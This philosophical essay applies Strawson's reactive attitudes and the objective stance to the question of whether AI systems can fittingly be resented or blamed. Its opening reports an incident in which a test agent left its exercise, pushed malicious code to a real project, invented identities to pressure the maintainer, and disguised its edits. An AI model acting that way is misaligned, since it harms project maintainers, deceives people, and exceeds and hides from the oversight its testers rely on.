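# Resentment, Gratitude and Blame Toward AI Systems: Strawson's Reactive Attitudes and the Objective Stance

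## Strawson on resentment, gratitude and the objective stance

Reactive attitudes are responses, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt, to the good will, ill will or indifference that someone shows in acting. The term comes from *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), which the British philosopher P. F. Strawson first gave as a lecture in 1962. Strawson had only human beings in mind. AI systems can now hold conversations, carry out long tasks and at times mislead people, and philosophers have begun to ask whether it is appropriate to resent, thank or blame them. Some answer that an AI system has no will to react to, so these attitudes toward it rest on a confusion. Others think an AI system can show good or ill will of its own. A third group holds that people can have good grounds for blaming a system whatever it is like inside.

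An incident from July 2026 makes the question concrete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, was running AI agents through a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters developers use to block misuse. One agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went outside the exercise to a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes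 are accepted, to approve it. After someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

The challenge came from a student who had examined the code and warned the maintainer. According to SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the student did not realise that the accounts arguing with him belonged to an AI agent, and for a while he doubted his own conclusion.

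Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting harm, and could not say with certainty when the agent understood that its actions reached the real world, or how far it took the situation for a fictional test. Suppose the maintainer learns all this and resents the agent. The maintainer might also resent the institute for leaving internet access open, which would be easy to understand. It is harder to say whether resenting the agent is apt or rests on a mistake about what kind of thing the agent is.

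### What resentment responds to

Strawson starts from what he calls a commonplace, that people care a great deal about others' attitudes and intentions toward them. If someone treads on another person's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt or malice. But the injured person will feel a kind and degree of resentment at the contemptuous act that she would not feel at the accident. Similarly, someone who benefits from a deliberate kindness has reason to be grateful, but not if the benefit was a side effect of another person's plan, which that person never intended and perhaps regrets.

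These cases differ in the quality of will, the regard or disregard for others that an action expresses. Strawson sees a demand behind the feelings. People expect some good will from those they deal with, or at least the absence of malice and indifferent disregard, and how much they expect depends on whether the other person is a spouse, a colleague or a stranger. He writes, "The making of the demand *is* the proneness to such attitudes." On this view, to demand regard from a person is already to be liable to resent its absence, rather than to lay down a rule first and then enforce it by getting angry.

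Sometimes the injury consists almost entirely of the attitude, as in Strawson's examples of deliberate rudeness, studied indifference and insult. The maintainer's case is close to this. The code was never merged and AISI found no damage, so apart from some wasted hours, the maintainer has little to resent except the attitude behind the fake identities, a readiness to treat a person as an obstacle to get past. If the agent had no such attitude, almost nothing remains to resent.

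The same demand gives rise to different feelings depending on a person's role in the situation. People feel resentment when they are wronged and indignation when someone else is. Strawson thinks indignation deserves the name "moral" because people can feel it on another's behalf. Guilt, remorse and the sense of obligation arise when the demand applies to one's own conduct. The student could feel indignation at what the accounts were doing to the maintainer, and also some resentment, since one of them had set out to discredit the student himself. Strawson doubts that a human being could have one of these capacities without any trace of the others. He finds it barely conceivable that someone could resent every slight to himself but feel nothing at slights to others, and regards such a person as a kind of moral solipsist.

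That link to guilt matters for machines because Strawson includes anyone wholly impervious to guilt, remorse and obligation among those toward whom people suspend resentment. So one has to ask both whether the agent disregarded the maintainer and whether it could be moved at all by the demand for regard.

### Excuses and exemptions

An excuse concerns the particular occasion on which someone caused harm. Strawson's examples are "He didn't mean to", "he hadn't realized", "they left him no alternative" and the plea that someone pushed him. Each shows that the agent may have had all the regard the victim could ask for, despite the harm. Resenting the act is then inappropriate, but the agent remains someone whom others may resent, thank or forgive for other acts. Strawson treats giving and accepting excuses as part of ordinary relationships, because things often go wrong in them.

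An exemption is a fact about the agent. Some exemptions are temporary, as when a man under great strain, or acting on a post-hypnotic suggestion, "wasn't himself". Strawson attaches more importance to the lasting ones, and lists the small child, the person with a severe psychosis, the person whose behaviour is compulsive, and the person whose mind has undergone systematic perversion. In these cases the demand for good will lapses or weakens, and so does the whole range of reactive attitudes. In *Reactivity and Refuge*, the American philosopher Michelle Mason argues that something in each case on the list either prevents us from inferring the person's will from what they did, or removes the grounds for expecting good will at all.

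Several of AISI's findings look like excuses. The agent may have believed it was in a fictional test, which resembles "he hadn't realized". In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to solve within its bounds, which resembles "they left him no alternative", although AISI adds that in some runs agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. But these findings are excuses only if the agent is the sort of thing that could have shown ill will and on this occasion did not. A landslide cannot be excused, because it has no will. A reader who thinks the same is true of the agent should treat the findings as facts about a malfunction rather than as reasons to think it less guilty.

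Strawson drew the distinction to address an older dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that prior causes fix everything that happens. His "optimists" held that praise, blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour effectively. His "pessimists" replied that effectiveness is the wrong basis for blame, because a person has to deserve it, and desert requires a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that the optimists' account lacked something, but he found it in the reactive attitudes, with no need for a special freedom. Determinism would not make every harm an accident, so it does not excuse everyone. Nor does it exempt everyone, because exemptions apply to people who differ from the norm, and not everyone can be abnormal. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*,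 traces his argument to a largely unnoticed picture of moral demands and relationships, in which it matters a good deal which capacities are ordinary. Strawson also observes that when people stop resenting someone, it is never because they have concluded that his behaviour was determined in a sense in which all behaviour may be.

If Strawson is right, the fact that an action was caused does not exempt anyone from resentment. It is therefore not enough to argue that an AI model cannot merit resentment because it only does what its training and input cause it to do. Anyone who wants to exempt the model has to name a particular incapacity. Strawson also claims that human beings could not give up the reactive attitudes even if theory told them to, but this claim concerns relationships among human beings, and it does not follow that anyone is bound to resent software. He allows endless room for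 criticising and redirecting the attitudes within the framework of human life. Whether to extend them to a new kind of thing looks like a question within that framework, and so one that calls for reasons.

### The objective stance

When we stop demanding good will from someone, we take what Strawson calls the "objective attitude" toward them. Later writers often call this the "objective stance" and its opposite the "participant stance", in which we relate to someone as a party to a relationship and expect regard from them. In the objective stance, we see a person as an object of social policy or a subject for treatment, as something to take precautions about, to manage, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid.

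The objective stance can include repulsion, fear, pity, and even some kinds of love, such as the love a nurse may feel for a patient who no longer knows her. It cannot include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger, or the love that two adults feel for each other. According to Strawson, one can fight someone whom one regards in this way, and talk or even negotiate with him, but one can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

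Some critics have complained that Strawson gives no argument for this. Mason supplies one, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If a man is standing on a woman's hand, she may offer him money to step off, or describe the pain so vividly that he steps off to stop himself feeling bad. Either way, his reason to move doesn't depend on her rights. She may also push him, which bypasses his reasons. Or she may demand that he move, which gives him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, one that depends on her authority to make claims on him and on his ability to recognise that authority. Quarrelling, as Mason understands it, consists in pressing such claims and hearing the other person's attempts to refute them. Quarrelling with someone who cannot recognise claims as claims is futile, which leaves only incentives and force. Gary Watson starts from a similar thought in his account of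 blame as moral address, a demand that its target must be able to understand.

The incident involved both stances. AISI stopped the runs, isolated the machines, tightened control over network access and planned live monitoring, all of which is management in Strawson's sense. The student quarrelled with the accounts, raising objections that they answered with justifications and denials. He was not pretending to quarrel, because he took them for people. Whether it was a real quarrel or only one side of one depends on whether anything in the agent could take his objections as more than obstacles to its task.

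People can take the objective stance toward someone without treating them as a mere thing. A person who cannot respond to moral claims may still have preferences and a welfare, and Mason insists that these should still count, sometimes decisively. Likewise, deciding that resentment toward an AI system is out of place does not settle how people ought to treat it.

People also take the objective stance toward ordinary, competent adults. Strawson says they do so to escape the strains of involvement, to help make policy, or to satisfy intellectual curiosity. For example, a man worn out by arguments with his brother may stop arguing and start managing him. Strawson thinks nobody can keep this up for long or completely, and that if the strain persists, the relationship usually ends. Mason calls such uses strategic and contrasts them with cases where the stance is fitting because the other person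 is incapable. Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, similarly separates reasons that concern the other person's capacities from reasons that concern the interests of the person taking the stance, such as self-protection or political advantage.

Sorting the reasons for taking the objective stance is useful for AI because developers have strong self-interested ones. An engineer who must find out why a model went wrong will study it as a mechanism whatever else it may be, just as a health ministry will study the habits of fully responsible adults as statistics. So engineers' talk of training and patching is no evidence that a model lacks the capacities in question. Bagnoli adds that taking the objective stance toward people unilaterally withdraws their standing to answer for what they do, and that doing this without good reason can wrong them. If an AI system never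 had that standing, taking the stance withdraws nothing from it. The risk of wronging it arises only if the exempting view is false, so pointing to this risk cannot by itself show that the view is false.

### Children and half-suspended attitudes

Strawson admits that the contrast between the two stances is crude. Parents of young children, he says, can take neither stance in a pure form, because a child is potentially and increasingly capable of having the full range of moral attitudes and of being their object, but is not yet truly capable of either. Parents therefore compromise between the stances, and the balance gradually shifts. They scold a four-year-old partly to train her and partly in earnest, and the scolding becomes more earnest as she grows, until it is fully so. Strawson's other example is the psychoanalyst, who holds back ordinary moral reactions to a patient's behaviour while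 working to make this restraint unnecessary. Strawson calls this a "half-suspension" of attitudes.

Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, applies the phrase to parents as well and argues that many relationships fall somewhere between full involvement and full detachment. He is answering an objection from the philosopher Shawn Wang, who imagines two thieves, Heru and Henry, stealing from Ann. Heru is very slightly less morally competent than Henry, and so very slightly less responsible, but Ann's anger is not fine-grained enough to reflect the difference. Wang argues that responsibility cannot consist in emotions if it comes in finer degrees than they do. Carty replies that emotions vary more finely than Wang allows. He cites research on fear in which animals' action tendencies vary closely with the size, speed and distance of a threat, and he points to the many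 small adjustments parents make in how much they mind what a child does.

This allows the maintainer a middle course, which is to partly resent the agent while also seeing it as something for others to fix. In Strawson's examples, the half-suspended attitude makes sense because the child or patient is moving toward a full relationship, and the parent or analyst holds back now for the sake of that relationship. Someone who proposes the same treatment for AI systems in general, because their behaviour is so uneven, would need to show that a system has some of the relevant capacities or is acquiring them. Uncertainty about whether it has any is a reason to be unsure whether resentment is in order, but it doesn't justify resenting the system a little.

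### Fitting, useful and understandable attitudes

Philosophers often phrase the maintainer's question as whether it is fitting to resent the agent. An attitude is fitting when its object has the features that the attitude presents it as having. Fear fits what is dangerous, and resentment fits someone who has shown disregard. (Philosophers disagree, as Carty notes, about whether a fitting attitude is simply one that represents its object accurately or one that meets standards internal to that attitude, but the difference seldom affects the verdict.) Strawson dismissed the appeal to an intuition of fittingness as "a pitiful intellectualist trinket". But he was objecting to the use of such an intuition to support a metaphysical theory of freedom, and philosophers now use the notion for a more modest purpose.

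A response can be fitting even when expressing it would be improper for other reasons. Shoemaker (2017) points out in *Response-Dependent Responsibility* that a joke may be funny even when a person at a funeral ought to stifle their laughter at it. He likewise treats whether to display anger as a matter for ethics and whether someone merits it as a matter of responsibility.

An attitude may be useful without being fitting. If public anger at Mythos 5 led Anthropic to train the next model better, the anger would have done some good, but we would still not know whether the model had slighted anyone. Strawson's optimist confuses usefulness with fit in this way when he justifies blame by its effects alone. An attitude may also be understandable without being fitting, like the fear of a hiker who leaps back from a coiled rope because he takes it for a snake. The student had every reason to believe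 that he was dealing with dishonest people, so resentment would have been understandable and, on the evidence he had, reasonable. It still would not have been fitting if there was nobody there to be dishonest.

Frustration differs from resentment because it is a response to a blocked aim and carries no view about anyone's regard. Most people who swear at a printer, or even hit it, do not think it holds them in contempt, so their frustration cannot be mistaken about the printer's attitude. A good way to tell the two feelings apart is to ask what would end them. Frustration with the printer ends when the paper comes out. Resentment of the man who trod on a hand can outlast the pain by years, then disappear when the injured person learns that someone had pushed him. An apology can also end it, since on Strawson's account asking for forgiveness is partly admitting the attitude that one's action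 displayed and partly disowning it.

Shoemaker draws the same distinction when he describes the relevant anger. It involves heat and aggression, a negative appraisal of an agent for some bad action or attitude, and an impulse to communicate the anger to the offender. Heyndels and De Mesel, in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, call it "agential anger", a term that excludes anger at a printer.

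Outward behaviour is a poor guide to whether someone feels resentment or mere frustration, and AI systems make it a worse one. Unlike a printer, a chatbot replies to abuse, often with an apology, so a person who is merely frustrated can behave as if he were quarrelling with it. The maintainer might type the same words whether annoyed at the lost afternoon or feeling slighted by an attempt at manipulation. Only feeling slighted raises the question of whether the reaction is fitting.

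### Whether blame makes people responsible or finds them so

Many philosophers accept what Carty calls Strawson's Thesis, that someone is morally responsible for a wrong act if and only if they are an appropriate target of reactive attitudes for it. They disagree about which of these conditions explains the other.

On the response-independent reading, a person is responsible because she meets certain conditions, such as acting knowingly and with control, and resentment is appropriate because she is responsible. Most people would explain it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* likewise describes blame as a response that may follow the judgement that a person is responsible for something bad. The response-dependent reading reverses the order, so that a person is responsible because she is an appropriate target of the attitudes. Strawson never argues explicitly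 for this second reading, though many readers find it in his remark that the framework of attitudes neither needs nor permits external justification.

The crudest version of response-dependence holds that to be blameworthy is to be something people are typically disposed to get angry at. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected in 1993 that a society might resent people with profound intellectual disabilities, or refuse to hold women and minorities responsible for anything. Such a society would be wrong about who is responsible, but this version implies that it could not be, because its own habits would settle the question.

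Shoemaker accepts the objection and defends a subtler version, on which to be blameworthy is to merit anger, whether or not anyone feels it. He argues by analogy with humor. Laurel and Hardy's struggle to move a piano, Swift's *A Modest Proposal* and two small boys laughing at a rude noise from a ketchup bottle are all funny. Theorists have proposed that funny things are all incongruous, but a Dalí painting is incongruous and is baffling rather than funny. Each attempt to repair the theory restricts it to things that are incongruous *in an amusing way*. Shoemaker concludes that the only thing the funny examples have in common is that amusement is a fitting response to them. He then lists people who seem blameworthy, including a rival fan who throws a punch, an employee who obeys with open condescension, and a man who laughs in the cinema whenever a husband on the screen beats his wife. He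 argues that these people have in common that anger is a fitting response to them.

The readings imply different ways of deciding whether a machine is responsible. A response-independent theorist will set out the conditions of responsibility and check whether the agent meets them, treating the maintainer's anger as evidence at best. On the crude response-dependent view, an opinion survey would settle the question, because AI agents would become responsible once enough people were disposed to resent them. Fischer and Ravizza's objection applies here as strongly as before, since a society might come to resent its printers without that making them responsible. On Shoemaker's view, the test is whether a human sense of anger in good working order would respond to what the agent did, with no conditions fixed in advance, and the answer may well be no.

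In practice, Shoemaker and his opponents disagree less than it seems. He grants that anger in any particular case responds to objective features of its target, and both sides treat it as a factual matter whether an agent knew what it was doing or gave the maintainer's interests any weight. They disagree about cases where people accept the same facts but still dispute whether those facts warrant anger. Suppose the agent reliably modelled the maintainer's interests and overrode them, but felt nothing. A response-independent theorist needs grounds that don't depend on anyone's anger for saying whether this is ill will. Shoemaker would have to consult human sensibility itself, which developed among creatures who feel, and it is not clear that it contains an answer.

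### Three senses of responsibility

The dispute can conflate several things that people mean by "responsible". Reactive attitudes may be directed at a person's character, a judgement or an action, and in a 2015 book Shoemaker distinguished three corresponding senses of responsibility.

Attributability is responsibility for an act that shows what someone is like. A rich man who always slips away before the bill arrives is stingy, and his friends may think less of him without being angry. Answerability is responsibility for an act that reflects someone's judgement about reasons. If a club treasurer puts all the savings into one risky share, the members expect to hear what she saw in the investment and why she set the alternatives aside. Accountability is responsibility that leaves someone open to anger for poor regard. In one of Shoemaker's examples, a person at a party overhears their best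 friend mocking their disability.

A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another, and the senses may separate further in machines. When AISI writes that the agent pursued its goal persistently, it is describing what the agent is like, and a critic might add "unscrupulous" as a further description without feeling any anger. If someone asked the agent why it invented the identities, it would produce an answer, but that answer would bear on answerability only if it gave the reasons the agent had acted on. Resentment belongs to accountability, because the maintainer who resents the agent is claiming that it owed a stranger some regard and failed to give it.

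## The case that AI systems are exempt

Some philosophers would tell the maintainer that the agent owed nobody any regard, because no existing AI system has the capacities that owing regard requires. They have to say which capacities these are, because on Strawson's account nobody is exempt merely because their behavior was caused.

The most detailed attempt within Strawson's framework comes from the philosophers Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*. They see no good reason to invent a separate kind of responsibility for machines. A responsible machine would join a moral community that human beings already have, and its members would need to understand one another's blame. So they ask whether machines meet the standard that people already apply to each other. In outline, their argument runs:

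1. A being is morally responsible only if it is an appropriate target of reactive attitudes.
2. It is an appropriate target only if it has the capacities that are ordinary among members of the actual moral community.
3. Those capacities include having reactive attitudes, seeing other people's reactive attitudes as demands for regard, and responding to them.
4. Behaving as if one had these capacities is not enough, because emotions are part of what reactive attitudes are.
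5. Existing AI systems at most behave as if they had them.
6. Existing AI systems are therefore exempt, and the objective stance toward them is the right one.

### The capacities that responsibility takes

Smith and Vickers name three "core capacities": having reactive attitudes, seeing them as demands, and responding to them. They hold that a creature lacking any one of these cannot be morally responsible. Suppose a woman tells a colleague that she resents him for taking credit for her work. If he takes this only as a sign that she will be hard to work with this week, he has missed that she is asking something of him. If he understands this but cannot respond, for example by apologising or disputing her version, the exchange stops there. Smith and Vickers also require that he be capable of reactive attitudes himself. They argue less for this requirement, but Strawson supplies a reason for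 it. If demanding regard is the same thing as being prone to resentment, someone who has never been prone to resentment has never made that demand, and may know it only by its outward signs.

The argument that AI systems are exempt takes the boundary of the community from Hieronymi, who reads Strawson's word "ordinary" as "statistically ordinary". Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, discusses a person whose disorder of impulse control leads others to stop resenting his outbursts. On her reading, they stop because the disorder leaves him unable to have ordinary relationships in that part of his life, not because his outbursts have a physical cause. People come to demand of one another roughly what most people can manage, and someone who falls far short of that is outside the system of demands.

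This test does not depend on what a being is made of. Smith and Vickers say that being artificial, "a bit of code", makes no moral difference in itself. A human being who lacks the ordinary capacities is exempt, and a machine that had them would not be.

Smith and Vickers illustrate the boundary with a table, a baby and a psychopath. Blaming a coffee table for a banged knee, as one would blame a mugger, makes no sense because the table has no ill will to express. A baby who throws food can irritate its parents, but blaming it would be a similar mistake. The psychopath is the closest comparison to an AI system because he can follow social rules and pass for a full member of the community. Smith and Vickers hold that he lacks the ordinary capacity for empathy, and that people who learn this take the objective stance toward his offences, even if they stay angry and punish him. A being can therefore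 seem to have the core capacities without having them.

The word "exempt" covers both things with no will, such as a table, and agents whose will other people discount, such as a psychopath. Heyndels raises a related problem in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*. Hieronymi's 2020 book counts it as an excuse if an apparent person turns out to be a puppet, and he objects that an excuse leaves the demand for regard in place, whereas nobody goes on demanding regard from a puppet. Smith and Vickers say in a note that they are happy to treat an AI system without a will as never having needed exemption, since it is not responsible either way. But the two comparisons call for different evidence. Someone who compares an AI system to a table should change their mind if it turns out to have any will at all, while someone who compares it to a psychopath already grants it a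 will of some kind and would need to see that other people's claims could move it.

### Weak and strong AI

Smith and Vickers exempt only what they call weak AI, which mimics human behaviour but has no will. Strong AI behaves indistinguishably from normal agents and has an inner life. A strong AI with the right emotional capacities would be responsible for what it does, and resenting it could be as fitting as resenting a person. Intelligence does not make a system strong in this sense. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, an AI assistant called Winston arranges its owner's public assassination as the most effective way to publicise his big announcement. Winston plans brilliantly but has no empathy, and Smith and Vickers class it as weak.

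On one account, an AI must meet two conditions to be responsible. The moral community must be disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes, and the AI must in fact have the ordinary core capacities. People already seem disposed to respond this way. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which participants assigned fairly similar blame and mental states to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. Whether AI systems really have the core capacities remains an open question.

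Weak AI has no will by definition, so it is trivially exempt, but anyone who applies this to the agent that pressed the maintainer has to show that the agent is weak. Smith and Vickers concede that nobody can look inside an AI system to check, but point out that the same is true of a neighbour. They adopt octopus researchers' rule of ascribing a human-like capacity only when nothing else can explain the behaviour.

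This rule is much harder for a language model to satisfy than for an octopus, because the model, unlike the octopus, has learned from millions of human descriptions of guilt and hurt. Whenever it writes that it is sorry, imitation could explain the words, and under the rule we should prefer that explanation. But we would have to reach the same conclusion about a model that did have feelings, as long as it expressed them in words it had learned from people. A negative result is therefore a reason not to ascribe feelings to the model, but only weak evidence that it has none. Smith and Vickers are also less strict elsewhere. They write that any AI which "appropriately displayed and received reactive attitudes" would thereby show that it manifests a will. If outward display were enough to show this, they could not also say that a weak AI might act just like a person. If "appropriately" means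 "with real emotion", then an observer can learn nothing from the display without already knowing whether the emotion is there.

### Character, reasons and regard

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, asks whether anger at a self-driving car that has injured someone can be fitting. He also argues that AI systems are exempt, but instead of relying on one list of capacities, he makes the case for each of Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility.

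Tollon holds that attributability depends on whether an act expresses the agent's cares and commitments. If a considerate partner snaps because of stress at work, the outburst is out of character, so disdain would be inappropriate. Tollon argues that existing AI systems do not care about anything and so have no character to express. Any values they embody come from the people who designed and deployed them. He thinks that admiring or despising an AI system makes no more sense than believing that a car is refusing to start on purpose, which drivers sometimes say but know is not literally true.

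Tollon's argument about answerability relies on the difference between explaining an output and justifying it. An engineer may be able to explain a diagnostic tool's recommendation by tracing how the tool arrived at it. To justify the recommendation, someone must argue that it meets standards outside the tool, such as those of good medicine. The doctor who acts on the recommendation can do this, but Tollon holds that the tool cannot, since it offers only technical explanations. On this view, the tool makes no judgement whose quality anyone could assess.

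Tollon does allow for something more modest, which the philosopher Daniel Tigard calls "technological answerability". If a viewer asks why a streaming service suggested a programme, the service could answer that it was because of her viewing history or a sponsorship deal. That might satisfy her, and it might make people less troubled that nobody is responsible. But the answer would not make the service morally responsible, and Tollon warns that a company could use satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems in its design.

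Resentment belongs to the sense of responsibility called accountability. Here Tollon takes regard to be the ability to weigh other people's interests, and he argues that existing AI systems lack this ability and so cannot exercise it badly. Accountability also involves confrontation, in which the injured person explains the grievance and the wrongdoer can appreciate having done wrong. Tollon thinks that psychopaths are exempt because they cannot take up the point of view of the people they harm, and that AI systems cannot take up any point of view.

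But Tollon, unlike Smith and Vickers, exempts psychopaths only from accountability. Following Shoemaker, he says we still think badly of a psychopath's character and still expect reasons from him. Comparing AI systems to psychopaths therefore supports a smaller exemption than Tollon wants. If an AI agent were like a psychopath, the maintainer could not fittingly resent it, but could fittingly despise it and ask it to justify what it did. To exempt the agent altogether, Tollon needs his separate arguments that AI systems have no character and make no judgements.

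### Blaming robots as a mistake and as a wrong

In *Robots to Blame?*, Babushkina (2020) argues that blaming a robot is morally wrong in itself and also fails to meet the rational constraints on blame. She extends the second point to related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. As social robots move into roles that only persons used to fill, she wants to preserve moral practices that people can rationally justify.

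The claim about rational constraints fits well with what Smith and Vickers and Tollon say. The moral claim needs further support, because an attitude can be mistaken without being morally wrong. The hiker who takes a rope for a snake does nothing wrong by fearing it. Blaming a robot can do harm, for instance by drawing attention away from a careless manufacturer, but the blame would then be wrong because of its effects, not in itself. Someone might argue instead that blame acknowledges its target as a member of the moral community, and that extending this acknowledgement to a machine makes it mean less for everyone else. That might count against putting a robot on trial, but it is a less convincing objection to a maintainer privately resenting an AI agent for an afternoon, since it is hard to see whom this would wrong.

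### Which premises still hold

Some of these premises are about responsibility itself. If being responsible requires the core capacities, and mimicking them is not enough, no improvement in AI will change that requirement. But the claims that existing systems lack these capacities depend on what existed when the claims were made. Smith and Vickers thought in 2021 that strong AI was "quite distant", but they did not rule it out. Tollon limits his claims to "currently existing" systems and says only that none is conscious yet. These writers had in mind self-driving cars, diagnostic tools, recommendation systems and PARO, a robot seal that comforts patients in hospitals and nursing homes.

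The claim that AI systems can give only technical explanations is now the least plausible part of the case. An agent built on a language model gives reasons in ordinary language and appeals to standards outside itself. When the student objected to the malicious code, the accounts replied with bad justifications, offered in the course of a deception, but not with descriptions of a mechanism. A narrower version of Tollon's point still holds, because an agent has not answered for its action if its justification has nothing to do with what led it to act. Experiments can now test whether agents' justifications are generally unrelated in this way, whereas in 2022 the answer may have seemed obvious from the kind of output the systems gave.

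Tollon's premise about weighing interests has become ambiguous. The agent that invented several people to press a maintainer was using information about how humans respond to pressure. If weighing someone's interests means only representing them and letting them affect a plan, it is no longer safe to say that AI systems cannot do it. If it means being moved by those interests for the other person's sake, nobody has shown that any system does, and the exemption stands. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, says that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it. The overview also discusses the distinction between competence and performance. We often explain good moral performance in humans by an underlying competence, but a language model's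 good answers might have some other explanation.

Tollon's denial that AI systems have cares is harder to judge. AISI gave the agent its task, and an agent that pursues a task because someone assigned it may have no concern that would outlast the assignment, which is a good reason not to call its persistence devotion. But his claim that an AI system's values are a function of its designers fits the incident badly, because nobody had told the agent to invent identities. Its developers' work produced that tendency only in the way a strict upbringing may produce a liar. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that design itself excuses machines because it resembles covert manipulation, though he allows an exception where the design is loose enough.

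The premise about emotion has held up best. No one has established that an AI agent of 2026 feels anything, so if reactive attitudes require feeling, there is still no good reason to think that any such agent has them. Resenting the agent is then a mistake, however well it argues. But the premise exempts the agent only from resentment and the other responses that belong to accountability. The agent may still make judgements, and a word like "unscrupulous" may still sometimes be true of it.

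Philosophers and engineers continue to defend wider exemptions. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a recent argument, based on Strawson's reactive attitudes and Hannah Arendt's account of responsibility, that language models can be neither authors nor accountable. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent to take its actions as its own and to have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's words are like that reading. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word or word fragment and draws one at random, which he argues is not choosing. His argument also covers today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before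 they answer.

Keshet's argument rests partly on an incomplete account of how developers build current systems. He describes training as learning to predict the next piece of human text, with no sampling until the model is in use. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which a model generates whole attempts at a task and training strengthens the tendencies behind the successful ones. The model therefore learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from human text, though this does not prove that its words mean anything to it. Keshet also stresses that what a model does can be fully described as a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs. Such a description is not enough to exempt the model, since a complete enough neuroscience might describe a person in similar terms. His argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing means anything to a language model.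 He supports it with older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them. Those arguments are about computing systems in general, so they do not automatically stop applying to newer models.

### Whether many AI systems would change the standard

One objection to the appeal to ordinary capacities is that what is ordinary can change. Hieronymi imagines a society whose members all have only the self-control, attention and memory that people now have when they are fairly drunk. Outbursts and forgotten requests would stop counting as disrespectful there, so members would not spend their lives overlooking constant disrespect. She thinks standards also vary between groups within a society, and suggests primary-school classrooms and homes for people with impaired memory as examples.

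Smith and Vickers consider an objection to their own view. If weak AI takes part in most moral decisions, its capacities might become the ordinary ones, and a lack of feeling would no longer be abnormal. AI systems already do the initial screening of job applicants, and self-driving cars could soon be constantly making life-and-death decisions.

They reply that a group does not gain membership in the moral community by being numerous. If 55 percent of the world's population were three years old or younger, it would still be wrong to blame a three-year-old for murder. The full range of reactive attitudes would simply be inappropriate toward more beings. On their account, a moral community grows when its members realise that someone outside it already meets its standard, without changing that standard.

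The reply assumes that only members count when we work out which capacities are ordinary. This looks circular, because ordinary capacities are supposed to decide who the members are. Smith and Vickers avoid the circle by starting with human beings, whose membership is not in doubt. Hieronymi's drunken society gives them some further support. Its members still resent one another, though for fewer things, so their demands can settle at a lower level. Beings with no reactive attitudes would make no demands on one another. Weak AI systems, however many there are, cannot lower a standard that they take no part in setting. They might change it indirectly if people who spend their days giving orders to AI agents came to mind curtness less, but that would be a change in what human beings expect from each other.

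Machines that did meet the standard would raise a harder problem. Recognising them explains how they join the community, but on Hieronymi's theory their capacities, like those of other members, would then help determine what everyone may expect. Heyndels notes that Hieronymi accepts this for human enhancement, so expectations would rise if people's memory and attention improved. If a very large number of responsible machines with near-perfect memories joined the community, forgetting a friend's birthday might begin to look like contempt, or human beings might become exceptions from whom nobody expected very much.

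Smith and Vickers could prevent this by permanently letting only human capacities count towards the standard. But then the machines would be responsible members who never affected the standard that applied to them, solely because they were artificial, which Smith and Vickers say makes no moral difference. Hieronymi's view allows a better answer. She argues that people can criticise their society's standards by appealing to ideals such as equality, even when nearly everyone accepts those standards. Humans could appeal to equality in the same way against a standard of regard that only machines could meet.

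## The case that an AI system can show good or ill will

Smith and Vickers hold, as does Tollon, that no existing AI system has a will to which anyone could react. How convincing this is depends on what having a will requires. If it requires feelings, it seems fairly safe to say that today's systems lack one, but if it requires only wanting some things and not others, a machine might already have one.

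*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) defends the second possibility for systems that exist now or probably will soon. It begins with two taxi drivers. The first, Travis, cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them sometimes pays better when nobody is looking. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He cannot drive around the man, stopping would take time, and his passengers are deep in conversation, so he runs the man over. The second, Tesber, is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and has learned the same lessons. It detects a man in the same position, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does it.

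Most people would call Travis ruthless, apparently because he is indifferent to the man's life. Tesber, the car, seems just as indifferent. Someone who wants to criticise only Travis will probably say that "indifferent" is literally true of him but only a figure of speech when applied to a car. Altehenger and her co-authors try to show that it is literally true of both.

### Good will as a matter of desire

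They take their account of good and ill will from *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, which means for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Someone shows ill will when she acts on an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad. She shows a lack of good will, or indifference, when she acts as she does because she has no intrinsic desire for something right or good. In either case she is blameworthy for the act.

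A combat drone whose only desire in battle was to kill people, whether or not they were legitimate targets, would show ill will. A care robot that acted on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will, but only partial good will, because morality involves more than relieving suffering. Tesber's failing is indifference, since it has nothing against the man in the lane.

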